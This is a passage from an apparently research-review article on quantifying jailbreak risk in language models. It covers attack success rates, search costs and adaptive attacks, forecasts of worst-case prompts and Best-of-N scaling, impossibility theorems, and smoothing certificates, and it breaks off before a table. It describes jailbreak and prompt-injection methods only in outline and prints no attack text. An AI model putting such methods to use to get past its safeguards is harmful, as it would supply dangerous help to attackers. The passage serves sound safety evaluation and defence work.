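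Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex jailbreaks get, so defenders can hope to keep up. This conclusion is doubtful because an elaborate attack in neutral language counts as a normal conversation under their labels, so they are comparing toxic conversations with non-toxic ones. The results suggest that a filter for strange or complicated text would miss many conversations in which a model gives toxic answers. Creo and colleagues also warn that the pattern could change if researchers publish more sophisticated attacks that others can copy.

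### How similar texts can be a large shift

Two collections of prompts can have the same average length, vocabulary and predictability without sharing a single prompt. The density ratio is a much stricter test because it compares the probability of each exact prompt. Ordinary users send an enormous number of different prompts, each very unlikely, while an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly.

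The earlier example used random tokens, but the same problem arises with ordinary language. If each token of a 555-token jailbreak has a 5% probability given the ones before it, the probability that an ordinary user types exactly this text is 0.05⁵⁵⁵, or about 10⁻⁷²². An attacker who sends only this prompt has a KL divergence of about 1,660 nats from ordinary users, even though no measure of style would single out the prompt.

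Small edits can have a large effect too. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rate of about 71% of the jailbreak prompts fell below 10%, which led Shen and colleagues to suspect a new, undisclosed safeguard. They then took the most effective prompts and changed a few of the words:

| Share of words changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 77.8% |
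| 10% | 85.7% |

The edited prompts would look almost the same as the originals to a human reader, but a set built only by reweighting the originals can't include them.

A Wasserstein set handles this better in principle, because it can include nearby texts at a small radius. But harm can change quickly over that distance. If distance is the share of words changed, the success rate rose by 0.30 over a distance of 0.05, or about 6 per unit. At that rate, the limit on added harm, L · r, stays below 0.001 only if attackers change fewer than one word in 6,000 on average.

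### The same model with and without an attack

The most direct way to measure an attack's effect is to send a model the same harmful requests with and without the attack. FAR.AI has done this with two Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

One of these is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. About two weeks later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when they used the same short text with every request.

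The other model is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined in May 2026. It refused every direct request in every domain they tested. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official interface:

| Origin of the attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model, unchanged | About 15 minutes | 100% |
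| New | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The lowest rate for any domain was 98%. The public jailbreak had been circulating on social media, so an attacker only had to find the text and copy it. Creo and colleagues warned about this kind of copying. DeepSeek can add protections to its own service, but it can't change the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

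Other models also show a gap between direct and adversarial requests. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a 2025 evaluation of ten commercial models, found that direct requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded 33.8% of the time, while one type of attack succeeded 86.0% of the time. This gap is smaller than the one for the previous two models, mainly because direct requests succeeded so often. Attack success rates for individual models ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small model from Mistral.

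The bounds on shifted prompts can be turned around to give a minimum size for these shifts. If harm rises from 0.3% to 99.4%, the two distributions of prompts must be at least this far apart:

| Measure | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.991 |
| Density ratio | 331 |
| Chi-square | 328 |
| KL | 5.7 nats |

The true distances are probably much larger, since people who make direct requests don't normally add the attack text. Ordinary traffic is even further away, because hardly anyone asks for help with a weapon. Even the minimum distances are too large for robust training as researchers have practised it. Mandal and colleagues' reward model was already getting worse at a total variation radius of 0.4.

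A success rate doesn't measure how much the answers help an attacker. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so the attack didn't make the answers useless. But models also differ in what they can do. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, American and British government testers found that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, however, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

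### Attack rates for the newest models

The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan is a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, partly with attacks from its own public contests. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons estimate the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The results for three models from November 2026 were:

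| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are far below the 99.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Gray Swan's rate describes a typical attempt, whereas FAR.AI reported the success rate of a method it already knew to work. An attacker who finds such a method can use it every time.

Gray Swan's contest from 16 to 27 November 2026 shows how much an attack's success depends on the attacker. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308, or 2.8%, broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

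The overall rate of 2.8% is therefore an average over skilled and unskilled people, and H(A) depends on who the attackers are. A developer worried about experts would want the rate for the most successful participants. That rate would be considerably higher than 2.8%, unless those participants had more successes only because they made more attempts.

Repeated attempts raise the risk too. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts to bypass GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and sometimes repeat an idea that can't work, so the success rate per attempt may not accurately predict the risk from many attempts.

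### What an attack costs

FAR.AI's cost estimates account for the search for a jailbreak. For the technical report behind them, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced attacker on the flagship models that four companies offered in July 2026.

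To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to pass three rounds in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It first had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that domain. As a baseline, Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests from the five domains ten times without any attack, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten answers was harmful.

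| Model | Direct requests answered | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

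Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on direct requests. When Timm and colleagues attacked both models, they found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are a real counterpart to the earlier pair, which had the same average harm but very different security. Testing with direct requests alone could not have revealed this difference.

The $58 is the amount spent on testing Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, but has to pay for extra tests to confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues estimate that this would cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Biology is an exception, because the random search found no universal biological jailbreak for either model. Changing the assumptions altered these amounts considerably, but Grok always cost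 less to jailbreak than Gemini.

All the estimates cover only what the companies charge for using their models. They leave out the attacker's time and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost someone starting from nothing.

The $14,200 figure is calculated differently because no search succeeded. It relies on the same statistical rule as the limit of 3/n for tests without a failure. The calculation assumes that the candidates could have included about three successes, the most that is compatible with finding none at 95% confidence. The result applies to attackers who draw at random from the same pool of combinations. An attacker with a better idea might pay much less, and AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak has obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

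The search may also have rejected some jailbreaks that worked. Timm and colleagues had people check 600 of the automated graders' verdicts and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the harmful answers. If they missed the same share everywhere, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would have scored only about 69%, too low to count as universal. The check included no successful attacks on Claude or GPT models, so the error rate for the best-defended models is unknown.

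*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that a high price for attacking one model protects the public only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere, and suggests that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. Among these four models, the relevant budget is then closer to $58 than to $14,200, if the cheapest model to attack is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards partly for this reason.

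The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures attackers' effort in expert time. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, an increase of about 40 times. He counts only universal jailbreaks that give accurate help throughout a long, harmful project, so a single offensive answer doesn't qualify.

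This is a real improvement, but his team still broke every system it tested, and 7 hours is about one working day. Protection was also uneven. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models aren't automatically more secure, since scores on capability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the gains to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards.

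FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. When Timm and colleagues sent Claude Fable 5 direct requests, the service blocked every one before the model started to answer. They believe the strongest safeguards come from more than a year of work on several layers of defence, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Meanwhile, a successful jailbreak has become more valuable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with PhDs on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology.

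### Attackers who adapt

Timm and colleagues prepared all their attacks in advance and didn't adjust them to a model's answers. They left out methods that search for a weakness in one particular model, because running these on every request would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where their own search found nothing.

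Experience alone made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to either model, so an attacker who did so might have more success.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models against single-message attacks and against attackers who could continue the conversation and adapt. They work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in finding problems, but they tested every model both ways. Cisco reports that success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-message attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for adaptive ones. The models' ranking also changed, so a developer who picks the safest model by its single-message score may pick the wrong one.

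Adaptive attacks have also beaten many published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and against commands hidden in the text a model reads. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues designed their attacks for each defence and kept improving them, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original tests may have been accurate for the attacks they used, but the people who made those attacks weren't trying to beat that particular defence.

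## Can tests on a small sample predict the worst prompt?

Even if nobody adapts an attack to the model, a test can miss a failure because the test is small. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets a harmful answer. A developer who tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing one. After release, a service that handles a million prompts a day would give about ten harmful answers daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events that never occurred during testing can occur regularly in deployment.

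Several research groups have tried to predict failures on worst-case prompts by testing a small sample of prompts. Most measure how close the model came to failing, which is informative even if the model refused every time.

### The chance of at least one failure

If each of n independent tries has probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore

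1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer. That makes one harmful answer a day on average, and about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

In the formula, p is the average harm H(P) when n random users each send one prompt, and the prompt's own harm probability h(x) when one person sends the same prompt n times.

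The difference matters for average success rates over a set of prompts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, apply the formula to each prompt separately and then take the average:

success rate after k tries = average of [1 − (1 − h(x))ᵏ].

Suppose half of a set of harmful requests never work and the other half each work 2% of the time. After 100 tries at each request, about 43% of the requests will have worked at least once. Using the average probability of 1% for every request would give 63%, because it ignores that half of them never work. Predicting the effect of many tries therefore requires knowing how the probability of harm varies between prompts.

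### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict the highest harm probability among n deployment prompts from a test with far fewer. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the harm probability h of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln h). A harm probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, 1% gives −1.5, and 50% gives 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high against each score, and fit a straight line, ln(share) = a · ψ + b.
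4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives the score ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of h = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line means that whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln h for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line puts the harm probability at one in a million for the top 1% and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Between those two points, −ln h falls by a third, so the forecast has it fall by another third at each further step:

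| Share of prompts with at least this harm probability | −ln h | h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Even if the model refused all 1,000 test prompts, the developer should expect a million prompts to include one that the model fails to refuse about once in 15 tries.

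The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the plot in step 3 becomes a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues can't prove that harm scores belong to this type. They argue for it by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, and then check whether the forecasts work.

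Most of their tests concerned 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, and compared the method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The log error is the number of powers of ten by which a forecast misses, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Setting | Average log error | Baseline |
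|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 test prompts, 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts for which a key word is likelier than some threshold | 100 test prompts | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| The same | 1,000 test prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence, with one answer per prompt | 1,000 test prompts, 10,000 to 500,000 deployment prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
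| Highest probability of a misaligned choice on a multiple-choice question | 100 to 1,000 test prompts, 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts | 0.06 | 0.12 |

For the fixed harmful sentence, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

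An average log error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Larger tests reduced the average log error, from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

The probability of a fixed sentence is quick to compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same dangerous information. To include other wordings, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for key words. The forecasts of the highest harm probability had an average log error of only 0.17, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when that probability would exceed one half. This experiment gives better evidence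 about real jailbreaks, although a key word can also appear in a useless answer.

### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' chatbot prompts that a public dataset marked as toxic. They forecast the risk that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60.

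They trace the errors to several causes. Chance affects which prompts end up in the test, and this tends to make forecasts too high when the scores are plotted in the usual way. The tail may also curve instead of following a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast will be too low.

The hardest of these problems to solve is that a small test can miss an entire kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, the model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimized to extract it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the scores of the milder prompts is little help in predicting the scores of the optimized ones, and a better formula wouldn't help if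 the test contains no information about them.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model so that forecasts from the test set to the deployment set become more accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for training only to reduce the risk. Their method also made leaks much rarer.

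Such training could teach a model to fail in ways the risk score misses, for instance by revealing the password later in the answer. To check for this, researchers tested longer answers. The original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers, and the trained one leaked it in none. However, the method needs many examples of the dangerous prompts during training, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of attack that nobody has collected examples of.

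### Measuring rare answers to one prompt

Jones and colleagues' first step can take a great deal of computation, because finding rare answers requires so many samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

Testing each prompt only once also gives a misleading picture. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. They compared a single answer, for which the software always picked the likeliest next token, with 10,000 random samples:

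| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even a tiny error rate matters. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would appear in the last column. The increases vary too much for one fixed error rate to explain them, but some of the rarest "harmful" answers may be grading errors.

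To avoid taking 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample k answers from it, and correct for the change:

estimate of h(x) = (1/k) · Σ [p(y)/q(y)] · harmful(y),

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the original and unsafe versions, and harmful(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often therefore counts for only a thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can.

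This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from plain sampling. It requires access to the model's parameters, which a developer has but an outside tester of a closed model usually doesn't.

The estimates could also change greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, rephrasing raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. A precise measurement for one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of the risk from another.

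They then estimated the risk from n new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of the new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They used 30% of the rephrased requests as the test set and accurately predicted the risk from the other 70%, the deployment set. This was easier than the task Jones and colleagues attempted, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The split was also random, so nearly every request in the deployment set also appeared in the test set in another wording.

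### Predicting the effect of many tries

In a Best-of-N attack, an attacker sends many random variations of one request until one works. The simplest way to predict the attack's success is to plot the success rate against the number of tries on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues explain that this often fails because the plotted points come from the same samples, so their errors aren't independent, and because the curve may become straight only after more tries than the test includes. In their experiments, extending the line sometimes gave predicted success rates above 100%.

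They instead fit a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter distribution over values between 0 and 1, to the number of successes and failures for each prompt. They spend more of the testing budget on prompts that rarely succeed, because these prompts determine what happens after many tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same distribution in a method called SABER. They assume that each request has a fixed success rate per try and that these rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. After N tries, the share of requests that the model still resists is then roughly proportional to N^(−α). A developer who has measured this share after n tries can therefore predict it for a larger number N:

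share resisted after N tries = (share resisted after n tries) · (n/N)^α.

For example, if a model still resists 60% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.3, it will resist about 30% after 1,000 tries. A small α means many requests have success rates close to zero, so extra tries help the attacker less.

Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, used 100 tries per request to predict attack success rates after 1,000 tries. The test covered 159 requests, three attack methods, two models and two automated graders. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points and its largest was 6. A baseline that used each request's observed success rate had an average error of 12.04 points. The baseline underestimates the risk because it assigns zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 times.

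The number of tries can also change which attack is best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first try than a trained attack program, but more often after 15 tries.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that success can grow much faster when the prompt contains a strong attack. In their formula, the share of requests that the model still resists after k tries is roughly

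C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk),

where C, ν and μ are constants. The formula assumes a particular shape for the distribution of harm probabilities near its lower end. If some requests have harm probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the slow, polynomial part remains. If even the safest request has a harm probability of 1%, the exponential part cuts the remaining share by almost two thirds with every 100 additional tries.

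Adding an attack to the prompt changed the growth from polynomial to exponential for Llama-3.2-3B, but the growth remained polynomial for a stronger model from OpenAI. These curves describe how the models responded to the attacks in the study. A stronger attack could make Llama's μ larger or raise the OpenAI model's μ above zero.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) challenges both formulas. Any finite set of requests contains one with the lowest success rate. Once nearly all the others have succeeded, the curve depends on that request alone and becomes exponential, even if a larger set would still show slower growth. In Biroli's data, the curve became exponential later for larger sets, as this explanation predicts.

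Biroli also found that the exponent, which is constant in SABER, rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after a few hundred. Keeping the exponent at its value from a small test would therefore underestimate the attacker's success after many tries. Biroli's own model assumes that success rates approximately follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution.

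He fitted it to at most 100 variations per request and predicted the share of requests that two Qwen models would still resist after 10,000 variations. The predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. He extrapolated a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for SABER, but tested only open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 400 requests.

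When people checked answers from one of these models, only 14% of those that the main automated grader had flagged were actually harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter grader. Some of the success rates are therefore poor measures of harm. The predictions remained accurate with the stricter grader, so the formula may describe the shape of the curve well even if the curve's height depends heavily on the grader.

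### When the odds change between tries

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts are representative of future prompts. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of prompts but not in their distribution. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve step by step. Feng and colleagues warn that their predictions may change with the set of requests.

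Schwarzer and Niekum found that, in the password experiment, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and deployment contained the others. They also prove that two distributions can be very close in KL divergence and still have worst prompts that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough. A small distance between distributions can limit the change in average harm, as earlier bounds showed, but not the change in the worst prompt.

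An adaptive attacker violates the assumption more directly. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested this with prompt injections on web pages that AI agents read. On 1,024 tasks, the original attacks succeeded between 0.49% and 4.00% of the time, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise the injections for up to 64 attempts, success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

The formula for repeated tries shows that repetition alone can't explain all of this increase. Against GPT-5.5, the original attacks succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. Repeating them 64 times, with the same odds on each try, would raise this to 27% if every task had the same odds, and to less if the odds varied between tasks. The adaptive attacker reached 65%. For Kimi K2, the same calculation gives at most 32%, and the attacker reached 95%.

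A forecast can still help with attacks from a fixed source. If a developer tests a random sample of prompts from one attack program, extreme value theory can help estimate how the program will perform over many more prompts. The forecast no longer applies once someone changes the program in response to the results.

### Tracking the worst prompt after release

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers continue forecasting during deployment, though they did not test this. A developer would estimate the harm probability of each incoming prompt, track the highest estimate so far, and use the line to predict when it will reach a set limit. In the worked example, the highest estimate would reach 1% after about 51,000 prompts. The data would include new kinds of prompts as users send them, so the forecast would depend less on an old test set.

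This would require more than recording whether each answer was harmful, since one refusal is little evidence of a prompt's harm probability. The developer would need to sample more answers to each prompt or use a quicker estimate. Only the ten highest scores affect the line, so the software could stop sampling a prompt once its score was clearly not among them.

Monitoring would work best against attackers who develop their jailbreaks on the live service, because their near misses could raise the maximum before an attack succeeds. It would give no such warning if the attacker had already finished the jailbreak elsewhere.

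## Can safety be proved for every prompt?

A forecast based on test prompts can miss any kind of attack that the test leaves out. A proof could in principle avoid this problem by covering prompts that nobody has tried. But Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if safety training makes bad behaviour rare but not impossible, some prompts will bring it out almost every time.

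### A model as a mixture

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. It treats the model as a mixture of two imaginary models, Bad and Good. For any text s, the probability that the real model produces s is

M(s) = w · Bad(s) + (1 − w) · Good(s),

where the weight w is small after safety training. The idea is plausible because the training data come from many sources, some abusive and some polite.

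A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever component was likelier to have written it. By Bayes' rule, the weight of Bad after a prompt s is

1 / (1 + [(1 − w)/w] · [Good(s)/Bad(s)]).

An attacker therefore needs a text s that Bad is far more likely to generate than Good is. To show that one exists, Wolf and colleagues assume that the components stay distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence Bad generates adds more than β nats, on average, to ln(Bad(s)/Good(s)). After n sentences, this log ratio is above βn on average, so at least one text of that length has a ratio Bad(s)/Good(s) above e^(βn).

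With that text as the prompt, the weight left on Good is at most e^(−βn)/w. The average scores of the two components can't differ by more than 2, so the whole model scores within 2 · e^(−βn)/w of Bad. To bring the difference below a small margin δ, it is enough to have

n = (1/β) · [ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4] sentences.

If w is one in a million, β is 5 and δ is 0.01, four sentences are enough. If further training makes Bad another million times rarer, the number rises only to seven, because the required length depends on the logarithm of w.

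Some common defences also add little protection. If the developer samples N answers and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (ln N)/β more sentences, or about 1.4 more when N is 1,000 and β is 5. If a system prompt encourages good behaviour, the attacker has to add text roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies increase the weight of Good, so the attacker has to write more than in a single prompt.

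### What the theorem assumes

In the abstract of Wolf and colleagues' first version, from April 2023, the result applies to "any behavior that has a finite probability". The later version adds "within the limits of this framework". This qualification is important because in the model described earlier, with evenly spread harm, harm is possible but no prompt can make it more likely.

The theorem doesn't apply to that model because no way of splitting it into Good and Bad satisfies the assumptions. Bad must score below zero on average after every possible prompt and remain distinguishable from Good however long the text becomes, and a non-zero probability of harm doesn't guarantee either condition.

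Real models respond strongly to context, so they might behave like the mixture. Wolf and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract Bad from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as a stand-in for Bad. They gave the original model prompts that the copy had written. It began to behave badly after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicted, and a system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

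In the same experiments, β was about a fifth as large for a model without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training from human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would partly cancel the benefit.

The experiment supports the proposed mechanism for attitudes. It provides less evidence about weapons, because the framework scores only the next sentence and an attacker needs long, accurate instructions. The formula gives a prompt length that is enough for an attack, but shorter prompts may also work, so capping prompt length would not make a model provably safe.

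The theorem doesn't measure the attacker's effort either, so it is compatible with Timm and colleagues' failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. It also doesn't automatically cover a model behind separate filters, because the whole system would have to satisfy the assumptions, including the one about Bad.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different framework. They model whole passages instead of single sentences and divide each prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query that asks about it. The attacker may change only the query. They conclude that jailbreaks cannot be prevented if safety training leaves harmful answers possible and the model still gives meaningful answers.

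Their second condition excludes a model that gives every prompt the same refusal. Su and colleagues also propose a change to RLHF that made models harder to jailbreak on two sets of harmful requests without lowering their score on a general measure of performance. Even if jailbreaks are unpreventable in their sense, developers can make them less common.

### Defences that lack a proof

The negative theorems assume the attacker can write any prompt, or at least any query. A developer may be able to prove more by considering only small changes to a known harmful request. Testing alone can't prove that all such changes are safe, because an untested one might still succeed as an attack.

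Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of attack matters. They improved an existing program that appends 20 optimized tokens to a harmful request, and gave it full access to the model and its defences. They tested it on three open models against four defences that use no randomness, including a filter for unnatural text and added safety instructions. The attack succeeded on every request, except on Llama2-7B, where one defence stopped it for 2% of requests.

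Chen and colleagues point out that such defences can still be practical, because real attackers often know much less about a closed model. But developers of open-weight models can't rely on that secrecy.

Three defences that randomly alter the prompt did better, stopping the attack for 62% to 88% of requests. Chen and colleagues don't take these figures as evidence of real security. Random changes make it hard for an attack program to tell which tokens are helping, so it may miss a prompt that works. For random defences, however, researchers can prove a minimum level of protection against every attack within a stated limit.

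### Certificates from random noise

Suppose a detector classifies each prompt as harmful or harmless. Randomized smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of a prompt x and calculates g(x), the share it flags as harmful. If g(x) is above a threshold, the software blocks the prompt.

In the simplest version, the software masks each token with probability m. If an attacker changes d tokens, the software masks all of them with probability m^d. In that case, the noisy copies of the attacked prompt look just like those of the original, and the detector treats them in the same way. Even if it flags none of the remaining copies,

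g(attacked prompt) ≥ g(original prompt) − (1 − m^d).

This is the total variation bound again, with 1 − m^d as the distance between the two distributions of noisy copies. The bound was of little use for whole populations of prompts because attackers choose how far to shift the distribution of prompts. Here the developer chooses the noise, and the distance then depends only on the number of changed tokens.

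Other types of noise require a longer calculation. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the noisy copies of the original prompt. In the worst case, these are the copies whose probability falls most, in relative terms, under the attack. To find them, the software sorts all possible copies by the ratio of their probability under the attacked prompt to their probability under the original. It then adds copies, starting from the lowest ratio, until they make up 90% of the original distribution. The share of the attacked prompt's noisy copies that fall in this group is the guaranteed value of g.

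This procedure solves a version of the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about packing items with different weights and values. Chen and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible using only the value of g for the original prompt.

They calculated certificates for requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The figures show how many changes a certificate covers on average, either anywhere in the request or in a suffix that the attacker appends:

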